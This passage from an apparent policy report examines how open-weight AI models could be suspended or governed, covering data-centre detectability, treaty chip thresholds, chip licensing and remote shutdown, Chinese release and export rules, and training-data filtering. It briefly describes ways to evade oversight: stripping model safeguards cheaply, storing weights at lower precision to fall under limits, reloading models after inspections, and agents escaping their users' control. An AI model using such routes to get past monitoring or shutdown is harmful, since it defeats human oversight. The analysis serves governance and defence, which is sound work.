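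These thresholds work while a developer is using thousands of chips to train a model. Someone who later downloads that model needs far fewer chips and does no training, so they have nothing to report. They may also get the model to do more than its developer did. Ansari points out that a finished model can do harder tasks if its user lets it reason for longer, has it try many times or connects it to software tools, none of which adds to the training total.

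### The smallest data centre that outsiders can find

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement has to be under supervision. They divide this into three problems:

- stopping people from using supervised chips for banned work
- making sure that new chips go only to supervised facilities
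- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They expect that governments can solve the first two problems. Inspectors can cut the power to a facility they know about, and governments can halt production at factories they can't monitor. Finding hidden chips gets much harder when fewer of them are enough to matter. Finding them is also the main problem for downloaded models, which people can run on chips they already own.

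The paper measures facilities in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. It finds that, without deliberate concealment, facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW).

The main clue to a facility of that size is its cooling equipment. The facility could fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and needs only a packaged air-conditioning unit, a type found on 43% of US commercial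 buildings.

Electricity use also becomes less revealing as facilities get smaller. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, which most businesses don't. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. Investigators would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, but the list is short enough to work through. At 1 MW, the number of data centres is between 1,325 and 30,000, and large hotels and cold-storage warehouses look similar. At 100 kilowatts, a facility is lost among millions of ordinary business customers. An operator could also generate its own electricity, which would keep that consumption out of the utility's records.

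The figure of 10,000 depends on a single open study, in which a program for recognising data centres found all those above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they also can't rule out that operators could be hiding facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

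Sales records and informants can help where satellites fail. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

The paper covers only specialised AI chips, not gaming cards or ordinary processors. This exclusion matters more for a suspension than for a limit on training, because a gaming card is poorly suited to training a leading model but can run many small open models.

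### How much hardware one copy needs

The memory that a model's weights need depends on how many bits each parameter takes up. With 8 bits to a byte,

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At 4 bits, Kimi K3's weights fill 18 H100 cards of 80 GB each, or 21 with the 20% allowance for running the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 120 billion parameters, needs 60 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on one card with 20 GB left over.

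| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | 80 GB cards for weights | Copies that 10,000 cards could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 2,800 GB | 35 | 285 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 18 | 555 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 1,050 GB | 14 | 714 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 60 GB | 1 | 10,000 |

The smallest facility that satellites can reliably find could therefore hold hundreds of copies of one of the largest open models. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, a copy of K3 draws about 21 kilowatts, roughly a fifth as much as the facility in the shipping container. A copy of gpt-oss-120b uses about as much power as a small electric heater.

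A service for millions of people needs many copies. Suppose one copy can handle 100 requests at a time and 1% of users are waiting for an answer at the busiest moment. A service with 10 million users would have to handle 100,000 requests at once, which takes 1,000 copies. Running that many copies of K3 would take 21,000 chips and 21 MW of power, about twice the detection floor. With gpt-oss-120b, it would take 1,000 chips and 1 MW, a tenth of the floor.

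Investigators would hardly need a satellite to find either service, since anything with 10 million users has to be easy for customers to find. Small, private operations would be harder to find. Before the attack on Hugging Face, 1,200 agents communicated with one another. With the same invented numbers, that many agents could run on 12 copies of K3, or about 250 chips. Agents keep long records of their work, which take up memory, so the real number of chips might be several times higher, but it would still be far below 10,000.

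### What a draft agreement does about existing models

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. It shows how far a very strict agreement based on chips would reach, though it isn't a suspension pledge.

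The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ to train gpt-oss-120b, so nobody would be allowed to train such a model again, but people could keep running the existing one. Scher and colleagues write that, since the weights of many such models will already be public, "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them."

They do think governments could prevent large modifications, and they set a limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models. For gpt-oss-120b, that is a fiftieth of the computation used in the original training, much stricter than the European Commission's one-third guideline. But training below 10²² operations would need no approval. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about a week, and researchers needed far fewer to strip Llama 2's safeguards for under $200.

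To enforce these limits, the draft requires countries to bring their AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days. This applies to any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Countries would update their register of clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

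At 4 bits, K3's weights take up 1,400 GB, more than the 1,280 GB of memory on 16 H100s, so anyone running K3 entirely on AI chips would have to do so in a declared facility. The memory limit covers K3 partly by luck, since its purpose is to prevent secret training spread over many small clusters. The limit is also easy to avoid by storing the weights at 3 bits, with some loss of quality. K3 would then need 1,050 GB for its weights and about 1,260 GB with the 20% allowance, which just fits on 16 H100s. The same 16 chips could run 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b.

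Declaring a cluster would not stop it from running K3 either, because the draft allows people to keep using existing models. One of its proposed safeguards is to keep the connections between chips slow. This can prevent training while still letting the chips answer users' requests, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does. To enforce a suspension, inspectors would have to stop some inference and allow the rest, so they would need to know which model each cluster was running.

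The draft would not regulate consumer hardware, since hardly anyone owns 16 H100s. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by two-thirds each year. To keep up, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They instead propose restricting research that makes general AI more efficient, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

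Timing is the biggest obstacle to using this agreement for a suspension. A suspension pledge is meant for dangers in models that people are already running, but Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous model. They write that if simply running an existing model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures.

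### Why every copy would have to be monitored

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain why inference is harder to govern than training. To verify how people use a model, inspectors have to know about every running copy and check that each one has the required oversight. A small cluster that inspectors overlook can't do a very large training run by itself, but any finished model it runs has all of its abilities.

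The most promising of the proposed solutions is to keep the weights in a few data centres secure enough that even the developer's staff can't take them out. Other proposals are to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them, or to run one essential part of the model at a central site. None of these measures can be added once the weights are public.

For a published model, the remaining option is to control nearly all the chips that could run it. Scher and Thiergart think this might be feasible, though very difficult, for a model that needs more than about 64 leading chips. K3 needs 21 H100s. Scher and Thiergart think control is probably infeasible for a model that runs on consumer hardware, although controls on data centres could still help if consumer machines ran the model much more slowly.

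Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern inference and found that 15 rely on technology companies already use, such as counting each customer's tokens, logging requests and shutting down a running service. But these findings apply to large commercial providers, and Ansari treats locally hosted copies as a gap in coverage. None of the 20 was adequate against a host with a state's resources.

Secure enclaves are among the methods closest to being ready. These sealed-off parts of the hardware can certify which model produced an answer. A cloud company could use one to show customers or inspectors that its service had switched to a permitted model. The certificate would not cover the company's other machines, so inspectors would still need a list of all its chips.

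### Licences, location checks and remote shutdown

Engineers could build some controls into the chips themselves. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, which an authority signs with a secret code and must renew. When the licence runs out, the chip stops, even if it has no internet connection. An authority could therefore stop a downloaded model without finding the machine it runs on, by not renewing the licence.

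A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away:

300,000 km per second × 0.005 seconds each way = 1,500 km

The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting this key as the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

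With remote shutdown, an authority sends a command that disables the chip. The treaty draft lists this as one possible control when inspectors can't verify compliance.

All three methods act on chips, not on the models they run. A chip in a declared data centre can run K3 in the morning and a permitted model in the afternoon without moving, and disabling the chip would stop both. A suspension would need a method that can tell models apart, such as a tamper-proof processor beside each chip that checks the chip's memory against what the operator has declared. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such controls and expected development to take another two to five years.

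US law is moving towards location checks on advanced chips, though the aim is to catch smugglers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill requires the Commerce Department to have the chips' locations verified and to study further safeguards. But the bill doesn't force chipmakers to build in tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, and the department could waive some of the rules.

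*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which counts periodic visits to the buyer's site as a security mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips out first. This seems right, and the same problem would affect inspections for a suspended model, because an operator could delete the model before a visit and reload it afterward in much less time than it takes to move a rack of chips.

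Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package with few changes. Congress still had to pass the package.

The chip industry has reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

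### Chips already sold

New controls do little about the millions of AI chips already in use. Some could be added by updating a chip's built-in software, but Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse the update. Adding a secure processor requires physical access, so someone would have to find the chips first. Scher and colleagues think this refit would take one to two years once engineers had developed the technology, even if governments were already tracking the chips.

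The Chip Security Act wouldn't solve this either. The committee's text covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It therefore seems to miss chips that stay with their current owners abroad and chips that never leave the United States.

One might expect the old chips to matter less as factories produce newer and faster ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, and not on their share of the world's total. This is especially true of inference. If a million chips are unaccounted for and each has as much memory as an H100, together they could run about 48,000 copies of K3:

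1,000,000 / 21 ≈ 47,600

Many of these chips presumably belong to ordinary companies that would declare them if the law required it. AI chips also typically last only a few years, so if governments tracked all the new ones, the problem would shrink as the old ones wore out. But that would take too long if a newly discovered danger prompted a suspension.

### Privacy, sovereignty and cost

Monitoring inference intrudes on people more than monitoring training does. A training run belongs to a company, but prompts can contain a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's advice. Ansari notes that checking individual requests directly affects users' privacy. Defenders of monitoring can answer that inspectors don't always need to read prompts. Cameras and power meters reveal much less, and a secure processor could report only whether a suspended model was in memory. With a threshold of 16 H100s, inspectors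 would also have no reason to enter anyone's home. But such a threshold works only for large models, because covering every copy of gpt-oss-120b would mean monitoring people who own a single suitable card.

Governments may object to foreign inspectors in their data centres, some of which do military or intelligence work, and even more to a foreign power that can switch off their chips. Scher and colleagues reply that countries already accept inspections at more than 700 declared nuclear sites, and their draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities. Remote shutdown would need the unanimous agreement of an executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Each could veto the shutdown of its own chips, so the council couldn't enforce a suspension against either of them. Other countries would have no veto, so the United States and China could agree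 to shut down chips in Japan or Malaysia without that country's consent.

Critics also worry that a government could use centralised chips and monitoring to control its own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider it smaller than the risk of a few people controlling a superintelligence. Their comparison makes sense for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, but it gives much less support to permanent monitoring used only to enforce an occasional suspension.

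Inspectors, secure processors and new data centres would cost money every year, even if nobody ever suspended a model. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the cost to rise as the threshold falls and more people own enough chips to be covered. But they argue that better verification would pay for some of this by letting permitted work continue where inspectors would otherwise have to turn the chips off. That saving would be large in a suspension, since most of the work on a typical cluster would be unrelated to the suspended model.

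A group of AI companies could hardly justify building such a system for their own pledge. But if governments built one to catch smugglers or limit training, they could add a list of suspended models at much lower cost. Inspectors could then check the clusters they already supervised for those models. These clusters would include most of the machines able to run a model as large as K3 at full quality.

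## What developers can promise before they publish weights

A pledge should treat published copies and future releases separately. A signatory can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, but it controls a model it hasn't published. It can promise to delay the release, to test the model first, or not to publish it at all.

These promises would do little for a suspension if old copies stayed as useful, and as dangerous, as new ones.

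### How long old copies matter

Open models that have already been published soon become poor substitutes for closed ones. In May 2026, the best open model was 8 points behind the best closed one on Epoch AI's index. If open developers had published nothing better after that, and closed models had kept improving by 14 points a year, the gap would have grown to 22 points after one year and 36 after two. A customer who lost access to a closed model after the first year would have had to switch to an open model about a year and a half behind. Fewer customers would accept that, so the signatories would lose less business to open models during a suspension.

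A fixed ability to cause harm does not fade in the same way. A model that can turn a published security fix into an exploit can do the same with next year's fixes. It becomes less dangerous only if defenders improve, for example by getting fixes to users faster. Better software tools can make an old model more dangerous.

We can express this as a race. Suppose a model scores c on a hacking test, and a successful attack currently requires a score of D. Better defences raise D by a points a year, and better tools raise the model's effective score by b points a year. If a is greater than b, the model stops being dangerous after

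(c − D) / (a − b) years

With invented values of c = 60, D = 50 and a = 4, this takes two and a half years if tools don't improve. If tools add 3 points a year, it takes ten years. If they add 4 or more, the old model never becomes safe.

Tse and colleagues build a similar idea into their risk thresholds, which depend partly on how well a society can withstand harm. Software defences can improve fairly quickly, because one fix protects every machine that installs it. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines and checks by companies that make DNA to order, probably take longer to put in place.

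A promise about future releases could therefore ease the commercial problem within a year or two, but attackers would still have every dangerous ability of the models that developers had already published.

### What Chinese developers have promised or done

In December 2026, DeepSeek made the most detailed commitment of this kind. Until then, the company had published nearly all its large models, according to Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*. On 3 December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 found a new document on DeepSeek's website titled, in translation, "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, the policy has three levels, which depend on how a new model compares with existing ones.

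| Level | The model's ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | None beyond the comparison itself |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | An analysis of the company's red lines, strict safeguards, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
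| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No publication unless DeepSeek can show, and record internally, a sufficient safety margin below its red lines |

A red line is an outcome the company treats as unacceptable. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assigns a separate level in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model with a modest average score can therefore reach L3 for hacking, which avoids the problem with overall rankings that Kimi K3 showed. DeepSeek also assesses downloadable models separately from its website and API. It tests candidates for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, because people who download a model can run it without those filters.

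One weakness of the policy as a model for a pledge is that its levels are relative. They limit how far DeepSeek gets ahead of others, not how dangerous its models become. If another company published a model that could write serious exploits, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one at L1 with no further analysis. The rationale is that a new model adds little risk if people can already get the same ability elsewhere. But Tse and colleagues warn that small increases across successive releases can add up to a large one, even when each looks acceptable by itself.

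A model that DeepSeek withholds at L3 could also drop to L2 a few months later because American models have improved, even though its own abilities haven't changed. L3 may therefore work more like a delay than a ban. It probably wouldn't have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which American testers put about eight months behind the US frontier.

A pledge that used these levels would have to specify whether suspended models still count as part of the frontier. If they do, the suspension would not change the conditions for open developers. If they don't, suspending all the leading closed models would leave open models at the frontier, and any better model would fall under L3, which has the strictest conditions for open developers.

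DeepSeek applies the policy itself, and the safety margin at L3 needs only an internal record. It has not promised other companies anything, so it could change the policy at any time. But it has publicly accepted that some weights should stay unpublished, and other companies could ask it to repeat that in a pledge.

Other Chinese companies have acted without publishing conditions like these. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' hacking abilities, and then their biological abilities, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm." Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

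Alibaba went further when it unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. It therefore keeps control of the model and could suspend it like any closed one. Alibaba could also have commercial reasons for withholding the weights, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for access. It still publishes some models' weights, though. On 4 December, TechNode reported that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has only about 35 billion parameters, judging by its name.

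### The draft Chinese export rules

A government rule could bind developers that would never sign a pledge. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. China would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 23 of the 40 concern AI.

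The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The weights of leading general models would be restricted, so their developers would need a licence. Besides setting limits on computing and size, the draft covers any model in the world's top ten. ChinaTalk points out that ranking high on a single measure, such as usage or training efficiency, might be enough to qualify.

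China's draft export controls would restrict open publication less than the term "export ban" suggests. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson who promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source AI development. These exports could go ahead once the company had registered them. The government would gain a record of planned releases, and perhaps a chance to object, but it would not routinely refuse them.

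The draft also treats handing over technology differently from letting customers use it, and leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). If the final rule keeps this distinction but drops the easy licences for open releases, it would push Chinese developers towards hosted services, which they can suspend.

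The ministries allowed a month for comments, and Ding and Anderson still called the proposal a draft in mid-November. But one part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register certain transfers of the listed technologies before exporting them. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the list that introduced such a requirement alongside a draft. It suggests that a question on the registration form about exports without a contract may refer to open-source releases. The interim system did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights in early November.

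Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more open-source cooperation, which some observers took as approval for unlimited releases. Webster points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Chinese regulation routinely requires both openness and control. The October draft fits this reading because it offers open developers easier licences while creating a system that could later refuse them.

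### Limits, delays and hosted access

The simplest promise is not to publish any model above a certain level of ability. The level should be a score on a test of the dangerous task, because cruder measures, such as size, can miss dangerous models. As of 20 October, according to ChinaTalk, only four Chinese models had at least 2 trillion parameters, and none came from Z.ai. A limit of 2 trillion parameters would therefore have missed GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that wrote working exploits for Firefox. Developers could also design models to stay just below a size limit.

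Tse and colleagues argue that the limit should be lower for open models than for closed ones. Filters and account checks can reduce some of the risk from a closed model, but the developer of an open model has to assume that a skilled team will remove the safeguards and share the altered model. Ordinary users can then download it without needing any skill.

A developer could instead promise to wait before publishing. Waiting gives defenders time to prepare and testers time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights. Suppose a new model has a serious fault that testers have a 20% chance of finding each month. The chance that they find it within n months is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The table compares this chance with how far the closed frontier advances during the delay, at 14 points a year.

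| Delay before publication | Chance of finding the fault | Progress of the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49% | 3.5 points |
| 6 months | 74% | 7 points |
| 12 months | 93% | 14 points |

The 20% is invented, but with any constant monthly chance of finding a fault, fewer faults are found in each extra month than in the one before, while the model keeps falling behind at the same rate. A year's delay would make the model much less attractive to users. Open developers are unlikely to accept that for every model, but they might for the few near the limit.

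Delaying the release of weights works better if the developer offers the model as a hosted service in the meantime. People can use the model while the developer watches for misuse. A suspension pledge can also cover it in full, because the developer can still switch it off. Testers would need access to a version without filters, or they might miss what the published weights could do.

Z.ai followed this order with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then widened access and opened its API, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Ding and Anderson report that it also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. This gave some defenders a head start. But the staging did not keep a serious hacking ability out of the published weights, as Epoch AI's Firefox results showed about two months after the release. Z.ai either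 missed this ability in its evaluations or considered the risk acceptable. A pledge would need to state what test result requires a developer to stop.

### Weights that run only with renewed permission

In principle, a developer could publish a model and keep the power to suspend it. The developer would encrypt the weights and give each user a digital key that expired after, say, 30 days. The user's chip could decrypt the weights only while the key was valid, so the user would have to keep requesting new keys. To suspend the model, the developer would stop issuing keys, and every copy would stop working within 30 days. Unlike the chip licences described earlier, this would disable only that model and leave the hardware free for other work.

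A chip needs the decrypted weights to calculate an answer. A user who can read them at that point can save them and run the model with software that doesn't require a key. A permission check in the software has the same weakness, since it is separate from the weights. The scheme fails if even one person saves an unprotected copy and shares it.

A developer could prevent this only by keeping the readable weights inside a sealed part of the chip. The scheme would fail if anyone ever broke into even one chip that could run the model. Tse and colleagues describe encrypted weights and keys managed on the chip as promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

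Such a model would also no longer be open in the usual sense. Users could keep their data on their own machines, but researchers couldn't examine the weights and companies couldn't modify them freely. Users would need a new key from the developer each month, though many people choose an open model so that nobody can cut them off.

Renewed permission might still work for companies that host models for others. These companies run most copies of the largest models, and few would risk their business by distributing a cracked version. A developer could give them encrypted weights without publishing any. This would amount to a hosted release through more companies.

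### Publishing a model without the dangerous ability

None of these measures helps once a dangerous model is public. Developers can instead publish models that never learned the dangerous ability, so nobody needs to recall them for that reason.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this for knowledge related to biological weapons. Developers usually train a model on everything and teach it afterwards not to answer dangerous questions. Earlier research had found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could undo such safeguards. The team instead removed the relevant texts before training, in three stages:

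1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents about biology that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.
2. A program searched the training documents for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the documents.
3. A small model trained to recognise dangerous biology read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

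The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the data. For the strictest version, they skipped the third stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. A milder version used the third stage in the final part and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

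The team tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions on topics such as the genetics of dangerous viruses. They trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half correctly, where guessing would get a quarter right. The filtered models did much worse but showed no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

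This is a real improvement for an open-weight model, but a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that an additional safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Three hundred million tokens is also about 0.05% of the models' training data. The results show that restoring the knowledge becomes more expensive, but a well-funded group could use far more tokens and might still succeed. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the rest of what it learned. The questions test a harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, so a poor score is only indirect evidence that a model couldn't help someone build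 a weapon.

Filtering probably works less well for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved most of Moonshot's exploit tasks after the company removed cybersecurity material from parts of the model's training. Much of the knowledge a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge, which no developer would remove. Z.ai titled its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to Tse and colleagues' reference list, which suggests that the model gained its hacking ability as it learned to program. The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* isn't exact, though, because Moonshot filtered only part of the training.

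More ambitiously, a developer could train a model so that a dangerous ability sits in a separate module, then leave that module out of the published version. The developer could still offer the full model to vetted users as a hosted service. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this training method only at small scale.

Developers could promise that a published model will stay below a set score on tests of a dangerous ability, even after testers have tried to restore that ability. This would be easier to check than a promise to filter training text, because outsiders can't tell from the weights what text a developer removed. A pledge therefore shouldn't simply require filtering, though filtering would be one way to keep the score low enough. Filtering would not help if the danger were a fault in behaviour, such as agents that attack outside systems without instructions.

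### The dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026, a wide coalition of 235 companies defended open weights in a letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". The companies have commercial interests, but they also make good arguments. Some of these arguments are strong against a broad restriction on publishing weights but weaker against a narrow one.

Open models make it cheaper to enter the market, because a new company can build on an existing model instead of paying to train its own. They also put downward pressure on prices. If OpenAI and Anthropic drafted a pledge that stopped others from publishing weights, they would weaken their cheapest competitors, whatever their motives. Clubic reports that Beijing had already accused Anthropic of exaggerating AI's dangers to push Chinese companies out of the race. Competition authorities might also object if rivals agreed to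 withhold free products. Open developers would therefore need to help set the limit, and independent testers should decide which models exceed it.

Researchers also have a strong interest in open weights, because some work on how models reason and how to make them safer requires access to the weights. If the weights of the internal OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack had been public, anyone with enough hardware could have studied it, but they could also have run it again. Developers could give vetted researchers access to unpublished weights, but those researchers would then depend on the goodwill of the company they were examining.

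Privacy is easier to reconcile with a pledge. A hospital that wants to keep patients' data on its own servers needs a downloadable model, but rarely the most capable one, so a six-month delay would do it little harm.

Independence from suppliers is harder to reconcile with suspension. An open model appeals to a company that lost Fable 5 overnight because neither the model's developer nor a government can switch it off. No clause can make a model suspendable and also preserve that independence. A pledge can only exempt models below the danger threshold, so that fewer are affected.

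Anthropic gives more weight to the danger. Its recommendations for the industry would make it very hard to publish a model that could help someone build biological weapons, and Amodei wants governments to be able to block or reverse a dangerous release. Only blocking would work for open weights, so officials would need the test results before publication.

The US government, by contrast, has apparently left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety reviews. There is a case for exempting most of them. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier, and universities and small companies publish many models that pose no serious danger. But exempting the strongest open models makes little sense, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if a review misses a fault but can't recall published weights. The exemption could also encourage a company to publish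 a model to avoid a review.

The two sides also disagree about which dangers openness makes worse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk compared with a closed release, while DeepSeek includes it as one of its four areas. DeepSeek's choice seems better for a suspension pledge, because even if open and closed agents are equally likely to escape their users' control, only the developer of a closed model can stop all of its agents at once.

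### A sample clause

The following clause shows how a pledge could combine these terms. The numbers are placeholders.

1. No signatory will publish the weights of a model, or of a modified version, that scores above 50 on the agreed test of a dangerous ability. Independent testers will first remove the model's safeguards and try to restore any suppressed abilities.
2. If a model scores 50 or less but beats every published model on that test, its developer will offer it only as a hosted service for six months before publishing the weights. The suspension pledge covers it during that time.
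3. During a suspension, no signatory will publish the weights of a model that has the fault or ability that caused the suspension.
4. If an outsider publishes a model that scores above 50, the testers will measure it within 30 days. The limit for signatories then rises to that model's score, but no higher.
5. This clause does not apply to weights published before it took effect.

The third term stops a signatory from escaping a suspension by publishing its weights. Compliance is easy to check, since nobody can publish weights widely in secret. But a signatory that breaks the promise can't undo the damage, so the pledge should require signatories to submit the test results before they publish.

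Suppose that without the clause, four developers, A, B, C and D, would publish models that exceed the limit after 2, 4, 5 and 11 months. The clause delays the first dangerous release until the fastest developer that hasn't signed is ready to publish.

| Who does not sign | First dangerous release | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | Month 2 | None |
| B | Month 4 | 2 months |
| C | Month 5 | 3 months |
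| D | Month 11 | 9 months |

The clause gives defenders nine more months if D doesn't sign, but none if A doesn't, even though the other three developers have signed. The weakest-link rule applies here too, so the signatories should try hardest to recruit whichever developer is closest to the limit. The table also assumes that D works alone, but D could further train a signatory's published model with a score of 48, or train its own model on the answers of a hosted one. D might then be ready well before month 11.

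The fourth term covers what happens after D publishes. If D's model scores 65, the signatories may publish models that score up to 65. This adds fairly little danger of deliberate misuse, since attackers already have D's model, and it keeps the signatories from losing customers to D indefinitely. But D could raise the limit again with each new release. The signatories could instead keep the limit at 50, which would slow the spread of dangerous models but reward D for not signing.

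Companies that host models could give D a reason to sign by refusing to serve models above the limit. If D's model were as large as K3, most of its potential users would need a host, so D would lose much of what it gained by not signing. The refusal would have little effect on a model small enough to run on a home computer.
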